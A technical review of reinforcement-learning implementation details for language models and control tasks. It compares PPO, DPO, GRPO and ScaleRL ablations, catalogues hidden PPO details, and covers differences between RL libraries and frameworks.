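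The resulting recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips rewards with running statistics, adds a per-token KL penalty, and initializes the critic from the reward model before pretraining it. It also clips the gradient norm and the value loss, keeps only a small buffer of answers, and adds a loss on ordinary pretraining text to the policy's loss. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human judges preferred the PPO-max model's answers in 62 percent of comparisons and the pre-RLHF model's answers in 5 percent. On helpfulness, they preferred the PPO-max model's answers in 44 percent and the pre-RLHF model's in 30 percent.

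Those comparisons show that RLHF with PPO-max worked, but not how much each part contributed. Most of the tests modified plain PPO, so a part that helped there might be redundant alongside the others. Zheng and colleagues also aimed for stability rather than the best final performance, stopped many runs early, and did not study other model sizes. PPO-max is now mainly of historical interest, but its central warning about rising rewards still applies wherever a learned reward model scores the outputs.

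### Three additions that changed the ranking of PPO and DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why PPO did poorly in academic comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. An iterative version repeats the training on newly generated and labeled answers.

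"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" started with the PPO code from DeepSpeed-Chat, an RLHF library, and a batch size of 64. It then added advantage normalization, a larger batch, and a reference model slowly updated as a moving average of the policy's weights. The dialogue runs used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming runs used Code Llama with 34 billion. The score on APPS, a set of programming problems, is the percentage of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved. For CodeContest, the model generated 1,000 programs per problem.

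| Method | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | – |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
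| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

On programming, the answer to the paper's title question depends on these additions. Baseline PPO scored far below iterative DPO on APPS, but PPO with all three additions scored well above it. Anyone comparing the two algorithms with the baseline code would have concluded that DPO was much better, when the gap came from steps missing in PPO.

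Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the biggest benefit, but most of the steps in their table point to advantage normalization. It added 20.1 points on introductory APPS problems, compared with 4.2 for the larger batch and 2.1 for the moving reference. However, normalization was added first, when PPO was failing and had the most to gain, and the larger batch might have produced a bigger improvement if it had been added first. Removing each addition from the finished recipe would have helped to settle this, but the study only added them, in one order.

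Advantage normalization probably mattered so much for programming because the reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. If the critic predicts a reward of 4 on problems that the model solves only 10 percent of the time, the average reward is 1 and the average advantage is −3, so PPO lowers the probability of nearly everything the model writes. Subtracting the batch mean removes this shared error. In dialogue, where baseline PPO already worked well, normalization raised the reward by only 0.01.

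The table has no error margins. The CodeContest percentages are all consistent with a set of 117 problems, so one problem is worth about 0.85 points, and the 1.8-point gain from the moving reference amounts to two more problems solved.

### Four Qwen models and three levels of difficulty

By 2025, many researchers had dropped the critic, and papers on GRPO and its variants gave conflicting advice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested much of this advice in one codebase. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a post-trained, aligned version. The training sets contained 5,000 easy, medium or hard math problems. Each batch had eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and the loss was PPO's standard clipped objective.

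Several techniques helped only one type of model. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 slowed the loss of entropy in the aligned models and improved their accuracy. In the base models, the higher limit had little effect on entropy and sometimes lowered accuracy. Clipping affected only about 0.3 percent of the base models' tokens, so raising the limit could change little.

The best limit also depended on model size. The aligned 4-billion-parameter model kept improving as the limit rose to 1.32, the highest value tested, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 1.28. Liu and colleagues suggest a possible "scaling law" for the smaller model, but a trend over a few nearby values is weak evidence for one.

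They also found that with the limit at 1.2, the clipped words were often connectives such as "therefore," "if" and "but," which can start a new line of reasoning. With the limit at 1.28, most were common function words such as "is" and "the."

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 4,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 400-token answer. Giving every token the same weight worked better for the base models but made little difference for the aligned ones. Leaving truncated answers out of the loss helped with a length limit of 8,000 tokens, but much less with a limit of 20,000.

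From these results, Liu and colleagues built Lite PPO, which uses PPO's clipped loss without a critic and adds only two techniques. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the mean reward for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch. It also weights all tokens equally. Lite PPO outperformed GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO on both base models.

This is good evidence that several of DAPO's additions were unnecessary in this setting, but weaker evidence that Lite PPO is the best recipe. Liu and colleagues chose Lite PPO's two parts using the same base models and benchmarks they then used to compare it with other methods. Their published configuration lists a single seed, and small math benchmarks such as AIME are noisy. They also caution that the conclusions may differ for models outside the Qwen3 family.

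### A reward scale that should have canceled

Liu and colleagues found that normalizing rewards over the whole batch often led to collapse when correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, but worked well when wrong answers earned −1. They concluded that normalization is sensitive to the reward scale, though the result is hard to explain.

The normalization formula can't cause this difference. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles every reward and subtracts 1. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 2. The constant added to prevent division by zero makes no practical difference, because even one wrong answer in a batch of 1,024 gives a standard deviation of 0.03. The change also didn't alter the balance between reward and KL penalty, because the KL coefficient was 0.

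Therefore, either the two reward scales differed elsewhere in the code, such as in how it treated unfinished answers, or the runs diverged by chance. Repeating both versions with several seeds would show whether the effect is real. If it is, comparing the advantages each version computes for the same recorded batch would locate the cause. Huang and colleagues similarly traced a difference between two RLHF programs to Adam's epsilon.

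The result on standard deviations is easier to accept. On easy problems, the model soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation of the rewards shrank, and dividing by it made the updates larger and less stable. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference.

### Ceilings and speed

All of these comparisons depend on when training stops, since a recipe that learns quickly may level off early. Khatri and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by fitting a curve to each run:

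$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

where R is the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out math problems, C is the compute used so far, and R with the subscript 0 is the starting level. A is the ceiling, C with the subscript "mid" is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers first changed single choices in a GRPO-like baseline, training an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Each run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate answers and 16 to update the model, so runs took about two days in the first stage and more than eight in the second.

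The fitted values show why early results can mislead. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| ScaleRL variant | Ceiling A | B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Share of gain by 4,000 GPU-hours | By 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 answers per batch | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 70% | 97% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 15% | 66% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 12% | 66% |

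The small batch and the shorter answers would have looked better in a comparison that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours, although both have lower performance ceilings. Using a larger model raised the ceiling more than using a larger batch or longer answers. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights for each token, had a fitted ceiling of 0.71.

To estimate the noise, Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times. The fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so they treated differences of up to 0.02 as noise. This is more careful than most work on language models, but applying the same margin to other recipes assumes that they are as stable as ScaleRL. The baseline probably isn't, since it broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours as more of its answers ran into the length limit. Runs in which 10 to 15 percent of answers were cut off tended to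 get worse and not recover.

### Choices that mattered only in the baseline

In the first stage, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generate answers and those that train the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts PPO's probability ratios. The higher precision reduces this mismatch. Replacing DAPO's clipped loss with CISPO, which caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient, also raised the ceiling by a large margin.

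Khatri and colleagues found that reversing either change in the finished recipe had little effect on the ceiling. All the variants they compared in this way had ceilings within the 0.02 margin and differed mainly in speed. B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with the DAPO loss.

CISPO and the precision change may protect against the same problem. An inaccurate ratio can make the clipped loss drop a token's gradient completely, while CISPO only gives the token a somewhat wrong weight. Each change would then matter less when the other is present. Leave-one-out tests can't confirm this, because they never remove both changes from the finished recipe at once. One more run without either would have been especially informative. The precision change did help on Scout, where Khatri and colleagues tested removing it alone, so its value also depends on the model.

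The result was similar for the way training and generation overlap. In the older method, the model generates a large batch of answers and is then updated eight times on that batch. In PipelineRL, the generators keep working and receive the new weights after every update, even in the middle of an answer. The paper's abstract describes this choice as mainly affecting speed, which the leave-one-out runs support, but an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that raise the performance that training can ultimately reach.

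### Can a short run reveal a ceiling?

There is another possible reason why the early differences disappeared. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the middle of the fitted curve is almost a straight line with slope

$$\frac{(A-R_0)\,B}{4}$$

The curve fits in the first stage left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours and ended by about 4,000. With ScaleRL's fitted values, performance rises from 27 to 70 percent of the total gain over that range. A recipe with twice the total gain and half the steepness has the same slope there, so the data provide little information about the ceiling. A recipe that learned more slowly, or became unstable, could easily appear to have a lower ceiling.

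The longer runs are better evidence, but they are also easier to predict. Khatri and colleagues fitted the leave-one-out curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 8,000. By the fitted curve, ScaleRL had made 90 percent of its gain at the halfway point and would reach only 97 percent by the end. Their 100,000-GPU-hour run likewise made 93 percent of its gain in the first half. That run does show that the prediction depends on the form of the curve. A power law fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 1.0, whereas the curve above predicted 0.645, close to the actual level of about 0.65.

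*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the training data with an average R² above 0.99, although the simpler law has no ceiling. The paper reports that the plateau usually appears late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. Extrapolating to twice the compute worked well in math but less reliably in coding and planning. Most academic runs therefore cannot show whether a given detail raises the ceiling.

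*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) avoids the cost of large training runs by using a small artificial sequence-generation task, in which the base model, the prompts and the reward can be varied separately. When only complete success was rewarded, training could not get past the limits of the base model. A sufficiently detailed and accurate reward could teach behavior that the base model almost never produced. Rewards unrelated to correctness helped or hurt depending entirely on the prompts. These experiments are much better controlled than the large studies, but they don't measure how strong the effects are in a full-sized model. They suggest that an ablation with one base model and one set of prompts can give a poor estimate of a technique's value with other models or prompts.

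### What the cost rules out

Training 250,000 language models for 4,000 GPU-hours each would take a billion GPU-hours, about 2,500 times the total for the study by Khatri and colleagues. Even testing every combination of ScaleRL's eight main components would take too much compute. With two options each, there are 2⁸ = 256 configurations, which would take about a million GPU-hours at 4,000 per run. Researchers have instead used designs that need less compute but leave most interactions untested.

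| Study | Models in the ablation | Design | Interactions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Small networks on five robot tasks | Random combinations within eight groups, three seeds each | Within each group |
| Zheng and colleagues | One 7B chat model | Mostly one change at a time | A few pairs, such as the KL penalty with a fixed old policy |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B for dialogue, 34B for code | Three additions in one order | None separately |
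| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B, base and aligned | One technique at a time, then a combination of two | With model type and problem difficulty |
| Khatri and colleagues | One 8B model, with some checks on Scout | One change to the baseline, then one reversal in the final recipe | Only by comparing the two stages |

A fractional factorial experiment, in which researchers run a carefully chosen subset of the combinations, would be a better design and need not take much more compute. For eight two-way choices, 16 runs are enough to estimate each choice's average effect without mixing it up with interactions between pairs. Each option appears in eight runs, so the estimate doesn't depend on a single background recipe. At 4,000 GPU-hours per run, the experiment would take 64,000 GPU-hours. However, it can't fully separate one pairwise interaction from another, and training might collapse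 under some of the combinations and distort the averages.

### Normalization, the KL penalty and entropy

The results on normalization conflict less once subtraction and division are separated. The three options that Khatri and colleagues found about equally good all subtracted the average reward for the same prompt, including the one they called "no normalization," and differed only in the divisor. The code subtracted the average of the whole batch when Liu and colleagues saw collapse. If the model always solves a certain prompt while the batch average is 0.5, every answer to that prompt gets a positive advantage. These updates average out to zero over many samples, but they add noise to each batch. Baseline PPO in the study by Xu and colleagues subtracted only its critic's estimate, and it gained the most from normalization. A good baseline for each prompt therefore seems to matter more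 than the choice of divisor, except on easy data, where the divisor can become very small.

The studies also disagree about how closely the policy should stay to its starting point. Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical, Xu and colleagues got better results when they updated the reference model during training, and Khatri and colleagues used no KL penalty at all. The source of the reward probably explains this. The penalty helps keep the policy from exploiting a learned reward model. Test cases and answer checkers are much harder to exploit, so with them the penalty mostly limits what the policy can learn. Xu and colleagues' dialogue results fit this explanation, since updating the reference model raised the score by only 0.002 with a learned reward model.

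Advice on loss averaging looks contradictory mainly because papers use different names for the same formula. Liu and colleagues' "token-level" average is the same as Khatri and colleagues' "prompt average", and both groups preferred it to GRPO's average over answers, at least for some models. Switching the finished ScaleRL recipe back to GRPO's average left the performance ceiling about the same.

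The researchers disagree more substantially about entropy. Liu and colleagues argue that a higher clipping limit helps aligned models because it makes entropy fall more slowly. But when Khatri and colleagues trained with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, entropy fell almost identically in both runs, while the larger batch did much better on other benchmarks. They also found that the upper clipping limit in DAPO's loss changed the fitted ceiling, and chose 1.26 for their 8-billion-parameter model. A higher clipping limit can therefore help, but entropy alone doesn't reliably predict how well a recipe will perform.

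## Lists of hidden PPO details and disagreements between codebases

An ablation covers only the choices that its designers noticed, and it usually tests them in a single codebase. Researchers who tried to rebuild PPO from its paper ran into many other implementation details. Shengyi Huang and two groups of colleagues therefore cataloged the details in OpenAI's code, first for games and robots and then for RLHF. Later comparisons found that popular libraries still differ in such details, and that the choice of library can change an experiment's conclusion.

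### Thirty-seven details and the code they came from

OpenAI's PPO code changed several times after the paper came out. OpenAI published the first version in July 2017 and a refactored one, PPO2, that November, partly to make better use of GPUs by processing observations from several simulators together. It kept revising PPO2 until January 2020. The ICLR Blog Track post on the 37 details collected scores for three stages of the code.

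| Baselines version | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 274.8 | 20.7 | 1,590 | about 2,250 | about 1,750 |
| PPO2, 2018 | 114.3 | 13.7 | 1,299 | 2,316 | 1,669 |
| PPO2, January 2020 | 409.3 | 20.6 | 2,628 | 2,449 | 2,149 |

On Breakout, the last version scored 3.6 times as much as the 2018 version. The figures come from the PPO paper, OpenAI's documentation and new runs for the post, so differences in evaluation may explain part of the gap. The robot scores changed much less, and on Hopper the new runs varied by about 600 points, more than the differences between versions. At least on Atari, readers can't tell how strong a paper's baseline was from the name "PPO from Baselines" alone.

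The post targets the January 2020 version because it did well on both kinds of task and several popular libraries had copied it. It links each detail to a permanent copy of the line of code and notes any paper that discussed it. It also reimplements PPO in PyTorch and compares the learning curves with the original's, using three environments with three seeds each for every specialized group of details. The curves matched closely, as did other measurements, such as the policy and value losses. One debugging method was to give two programs the same seed and look for the first number that differed.

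| Group | Details | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 13 | Parallel simulators, Adam's ε, advantage normalization per minibatch |
| Atari | 9 | Repeating each action for four frames, shrinking images to 84 × 84 gray pixels |
| Continuous actions | 9 | Observation normalization, reward scaling |
| Recurrent networks | 5 | Clearing the network's memory when an episode ends |
| Multi-part actions | 1 | Multiplying the probabilities of the parts |

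The PPO paper left out less than the count of 37 suggests. The list includes GAE and the clipped objective, which are part of the published algorithm, and variables that only help with debugging. The post labels fewer than a third of the 37 details as code-level optimizations. It classifies reward scaling and observation normalization as environment preprocessing, although Engstrom and colleagues had counted both as code-level optimizations.

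Matching curves show that the listed details are together sufficient to reproduce Baselines, but not that each one is necessary, because the details were not removed one at a time. The post even lists value function clipping while citing evidence that it hurts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore overstates the evidence in saying that reproducing PPO on Atari requires all 37 details and that omitting any of them materially changes the results. Only the 13 core details and the 9 Atari details apply to a standard Atari agent.

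### Time limits, lost lives and stored actions

Several details concern the end of an episode. A Hopper episode can end because the robot fell or because the simulator reached its time limit. After a fall there is no more reward to collect, but a robot that runs out of time could have kept hopping. The critic's one-step target should therefore be

$$y_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{after a fall} \\ r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) & \text{at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

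Baselines uses the first line in both cases. The post treats this as wrong but copies it to match the original.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues had found no effect with robot episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Ignoring it causes a larger error in short episodes. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and never falls, so its true value at γ = 0.99 is always 100. If the code treats the time limit as a fall, the return with n steps left is only 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ). This averages 90 over an episode of 1,000 steps, a modest error, but only 37 over an episode of 100 steps. The robot's sensors don't include a clock, so the critic receives the same input for a posture near the limit as for the same posture earlier on.

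In Atari games with several lives, the code treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode, although the game continues. The critic then learns to predict no further points after a lost life, which gives the agent a strong incentive to stay alive. The practice comes from DQN, but the ICLR Blog Track post cites later work that recommended dropping it because it could hurt performance.

Another Atari detail is pressing the fire button after every reset, because some games stand still until the player fires. According to the post, no known paper describes this step. By anecdotal accounts, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from.

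In robot control, the policy can draw torques outside the allowed range. If it draws 1.7 and the limit is 1, the code sends 1 to the simulator but stores 1.7 for the PPO update. Storing 1 would make the update use the probability of an action that the policy never drew. Recurrent networks create a similar risk because an action's probability also depends on the network's memory, so the code keeps their training steps in order and rebuilds the memory from a saved starting state.

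Checking the probability ratios at the first gradient step on a new batch catches mistakes of this kind. Every ratio must be 1, and any other value means the program has not reconstructed the policy that collected the data. The post also recommends checking that PPO scores about 400 on Breakout. Many of the public repositories its authors had looked at did not reach that score.

### Five PPO libraries on 56 Atari games

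Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested how much the choice of library matters. They identified 23 papers that treated implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable, some of which used different PPO libraries for different parts of the same study. They trained PPO with Baselines, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou on 56 Atari games, using the same hyperparameters throughout and five runs for each library on each game.

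They scored each run relative to random play and a professional human tester:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL scored above 1, which is superhuman, but fewer than 15 percent of those with RLlib and Tianshou did.

The low scores of RLlib and Tianshou may not come from faulty PPO code. Tianshou's developers traced their library's scores to a misleading example program in the repository. This fits the library's own benchmark, which reports about 400 on Breakout. A user who starts from the example would still get a weak baseline. RLlib's developers had not responded to the report on PPO, so the cause of its low scores remains unknown.

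The three stronger libraries performed about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine games. Hundal and colleagues compared their source code and found that Baselines allowed longer episodes than the other two, which stopped a game after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. The table shows results for six of the nine games, with Baselines before and after Hundal and colleagues gave it the same limit.

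| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, 108,000-frame limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

The change removed the significant differences on Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. It may have done so partly by changing the measurement, because an agent that survives in Atlantis keeps collecting points until the game stops, even if it plays no better. Hundal and colleagues also found that the libraries clipped gradients with different functions and that only Baselines averaged gradients across processes. The differences between libraries remained when they turned off each step.

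With 56 tests at the 5 percent level, about three would come out significant by chance. Of the six remaining games, only Chopper Command (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹) would pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here requires p < 0.0009. The other five p-values lie between 0.006 and 0.036. With only five runs per library, the tests could also miss real differences. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL pointed to two other possible causes, the handling of time limits and value function clipping.

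Hundal and colleagues then repeated part of an older study with different code. In that study, Islam and colleagues had recommended DDPG settings for HalfCheetah, and many later papers built on their results. With the DDPG code in Stable-Baselines3, the recommended 400-300 network no longer beat a 100-100 network, and leaving rewards unscaled, as recommended, no longer beat scaling them, though neither recommended setting did worse than its alternative. Batches of 128, the third recommendation, still did better than smaller ones. These results come from five runs per setting on one task, but they are still a serious problem for advice on settings, because a reader who follows it with another library may gain nothing.

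### Twenty-five details for RLHF

Huang and colleagues used the same format for their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work. Their 25 numbered details cover the whole pipeline, and only six are about PPO.

| Part of the pipeline | Details | Closest match in control code |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 6 | None |
| General setup | 2 | None |
| Imitating human summaries | 1 | Adam's ε |
| Reward model | 10 | Adam's ε |
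| PPO | 6 | Hyperparameters, advantage whitening and, loosely, reward whitening |

More came from control than a count of entries suggests, because the entry on PPO's setup contains a table of inherited settings, including Adam's ε, the linear learning-rate schedule, GAE's λ and the ranges for ratio and value clipping.

Most of the new details concern text. Prompts can have at most 512 tokens, so the code shortens a long Reddit post by removing its last paragraph instead of cutting it off mid-sentence. Many programs use the same token to end an answer and to pad short answers to a common length. Since training ignores padding, the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using separate tokens.

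They also turned off dropout. With dropout on, different units are inactive each time the program computes a token's probability, so PPO's ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed. The test from the robot and game code, which checks that these ratios start at 1, thus applies to language models too. The original PPO paper criticized TRPO for not working with dropout, yet RLHF code disables dropout for PPO.

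Answers that are too long should be treated differently from robot episodes that run out of time. A robot's time limit is usually a convenience of the simulator, so the critic should estimate the reward that would have followed. A summary that doesn't fit within the length limit has failed at the task, so a penalty makes sense. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's code always generated the full 48 tokens, discarded everything after the first end token, and gave a fixed score of −1 if there was none.

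About a third of the entries are observations rather than steps to copy. For example, the 1-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy ranged from 51 to 77 percent across batches of human comparisons, and padding text on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by only 0.0005.

The evidence that this list is complete is weaker than it was for the 37 details. Huang and colleagues trained different models from OpenAI's, so they could not expect identical learning curves, but they showed that results improved with model size, as OpenAI had reported, and that their two larger models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Some entries are educated guesses. For example, OpenAI had trained on a million episodes but had only 116,722 posts, so Huang and colleagues inferred that it reused each post eight or nine times.

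### Same algorithm, different defaults

RLHF and reasoning researchers now mostly train with shared frameworks, which have kept changing, as Baselines did. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced the revision histories of seven of them, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, and found 426 changes that added or removed an option or altered a default. DAPO's higher clipping limit is available in all seven, but it is called `clip_ratio_high` in verl, `epsilon_high` in TRL and `eps_clip_low_high` in OpenRLHF.

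TRL's default settings for GRPO differ from the original algorithm in ways that are easy to overlook. The KL coefficient is zero, which removes the KL penalty, and since August 2025 the loss has given every token equal weight instead of averaging over each answer. TRL also corrects for mismatched probabilities by default when vLLM, a separate program for fast text generation, produces the answers.

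Frameworks can also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. RLHF with PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, although Lambert notes that other versions exist. The simplest per-token estimate of the penalty, log(π/π_ref), works in the reward but not in the loss. If the code differentiates it directly, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{ref}(a \mid s)}\right] = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

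because the probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty would add noise without pulling the policy back toward the reference model. Code that puts the penalty in the loss therefore needs a different estimate or a corrected gradient.

In June 2025, a developer added a corrected KL gradient to NVIDIA's NeMo-RL framework as an option, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix applied the correction to every run with a KL penalty. Pan found no new configuration option for it, so two runs with identical configuration files could train differently before and after the fix.

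### Failed checks, loss averages and timers

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 repositories for training and testing language models and examined what happens when part of a run fails. In verl, one reward program scores an answer 0 if the check times out. TRL records a missing reward as NaN and skips it when summing an answer's rewards, which produces the same total as a 0. OpenRLHF passes on an empty value when a remote reward model fails.

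Scoring a timed-out check as zero can be harmful with GRPO. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct, but the check of one times out. The prompt should contribute nothing to training. Instead, the seven other answers each get an advantage of +0.38 and the timed-out one gets −2.65, so GRPO strongly discourages a correct answer. The harm depends on how often checks fail, and none of the 50 repositories reported failed or skipped runs next to its main score.

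Masters and colleagues also point out that two of verl's options for averaging the loss give gradients of different sizes on the same batch. For two answers of 100 and 300 tokens, `token-mean` divides the summed loss by 400 and `seq-mean-token-sum` divides it by 2, so the second gradient is 200 times as large. Adam largely cancels a constant factor, but a fixed limit on the gradient norm is more likely to clip the larger gradient.

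Direct comparisons between libraries have mostly measured speed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU on an internal task, compared with 1,854 for TRL. On the math dataset GSM8K, the figures were 1,500 and 730. OpenRLHF's developers reported that one pass over GSM8K took OpenRLHF 1,657 seconds and an optimized version of TRL 5,189 seconds on the same hardware. Timings from ordinary logs are less comparable because TRL's step timer covers only the gradient computation and the weight update, while verl's also includes generating the answers, which can make a step look up to five times as long.

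None of these studies trains the same language model in several libraries and compares the results over repeated runs, as Hundal and colleagues did for Atari. The frameworks' public records don't provide such a comparison either. Pan examined 88 code contributions that added recent methods to a framework, and only 26 showed training results in their discussion threads. Pan also found 48 threads, out of 7,075, that described a training failure, but 23 of those named no cause. The most common named cause, in 12 threads, was a mismatch between the probabilities computed during generation and those computed during training.

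Testing individual components would take far less compute than repeated training runs. Researchers could give each library the same recorded answers, rewards and token probabilities, as Huang and colleagues did when they compared versions of Adam, and check whether the advantages, losses and gradients agree. Hundal and colleagues note that discrepancies are easier to locate with such tests than with full training runs, but the tests can only cover functions that the libraries expose separately.

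## Single-file and reference implementations

OpenAI's PPO code was public from the start, yet researchers struggled for years to reproduce its results. "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization", an ICLR Blog Track post, suggests that the code's organization was part of the reason. The post's links to the details lead to ten source files, and weight initialization alone involves three. The function that creates the orthogonal matrices is in the folder for A2C, another algorithm, where someone studying PPO would have little reason to look. A second file sets the scale of the hidden layers, and a third sets the scale of the policy's output layer to 0.01. The post recommends putting the whole algorithm in one readable file.

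### PPO in 322 lines

The simplest version in the post, `ppo.py`, handles small control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each of the other versions is a complete program that starts as a copy of an earlier one.

| File | Copied from | Lines changed (approximate) | Total lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ppo.py` | – | – | 322 |
| `ppo_shared.py`, one network for policy and critic | `ppo.py` | 10 | 317 |
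| `ppo_continuous_action.py`, for robots | `ppo.py` | 25 | 331 |
| `ppo_atari.py` | `ppo.py` | 40 | 339 |
| `ppo_atari_lstm.py`, with a recurrent network | `ppo_atari.py` | 60 | 385 |
| `ppo_multidiscrete.py`, for multi-part actions | `ppo_atari.py` | 36 | 335 |

A diff of `ppo.py` and `ppo_atari.py` shows all nine Atari details in about 40 lines.

The library CleanRL takes the single-file approach to PPO, DQN, DDPG and other algorithms. In *CleanRL*, Huang, Dossa and colleagues (2021) estimate that a reader of a modular library has to understand an average of 7 to 15 files, which can contain thousands of lines in total. They also found new features easier to add in CleanRL. Invalid action masking, which prevents an agent from choosing illegal moves in a game, took about 40 lines. They estimate that it takes more than 600 in a modular library, because the developer also has to change function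 arguments and make classes more general. This is a single example from CleanRL's own developers, so the usual saving may be smaller.

The ICLR Blog Track post also lists "painless performance attribution" as a benefit, because if a new version scores higher, comparing the files shows every line that could be responsible. This narrows the search, but the Atari version differs from the basic one in nine details, and only an ablation can show which of them raise the score. The comparison also misses differences in imported libraries, such as where PyTorch and TensorFlow place Adam's epsilon.

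### Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and Spinning Up

Modular libraries, unlike single-file implementations, let users train an agent without reading the algorithm, swap components, and test each one separately. OpenAI's Baselines provided many algorithms in this form, but its code was notoriously hard to understand. Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2021) report in *Stable-Baselines3* that automated tests covered 49 percent of the Baselines code, compared with 95 percent of their own library, Stable-Baselines3. As a compromise between the two designs, their library shares widely used components between algorithms but tries to limit how much code a user has to understand before changing an algorithm.

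The developers of Stable-Baselines3 test it in two ways. Unit tests check that a small piece of code gives the expected output, while learning curves show whether a whole agent trains as well as it did with earlier code. The curves can reveal problems that unit tests miss. The announcement of version 1.0 describes two A2C agents with the same code, hardware and settings, except that the optimizer's epsilon was 10⁻⁵ for one and 10⁻⁷ for the other. Their results differed greatly, but neither value is a programming error that a unit test would catch. High test coverage also doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. Tests covered 94 percent of Tianshou's code, yet its example program led to low scores in Hundal and colleagues' Atari experiments.

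A simple interface can also hide missing steps. Stable-Baselines3 can train PPO in two lines of code, but by default it rescales only image observations. A user who trains a simulated robot this way gets PPO without observation normalization or reward scaling. The user can add both with a separate component, `VecNormalize`, but must save its running statistics along with the agent. Otherwise the reloaded policy receives sensor readings on a different scale from the ones it was trained on.

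Libraries can also define settings differently. Users set the number of minibatches in Baselines, but the size of each minibatch in Stable-Baselines3. With eight simulators and 128 steps each, four minibatches and a minibatch size of 256 are equivalent. With 16 simulators, the same settings give four gradient steps per pass on minibatches of 512 in Baselines, but eight on minibatches of 256 in Stable-Baselines3.

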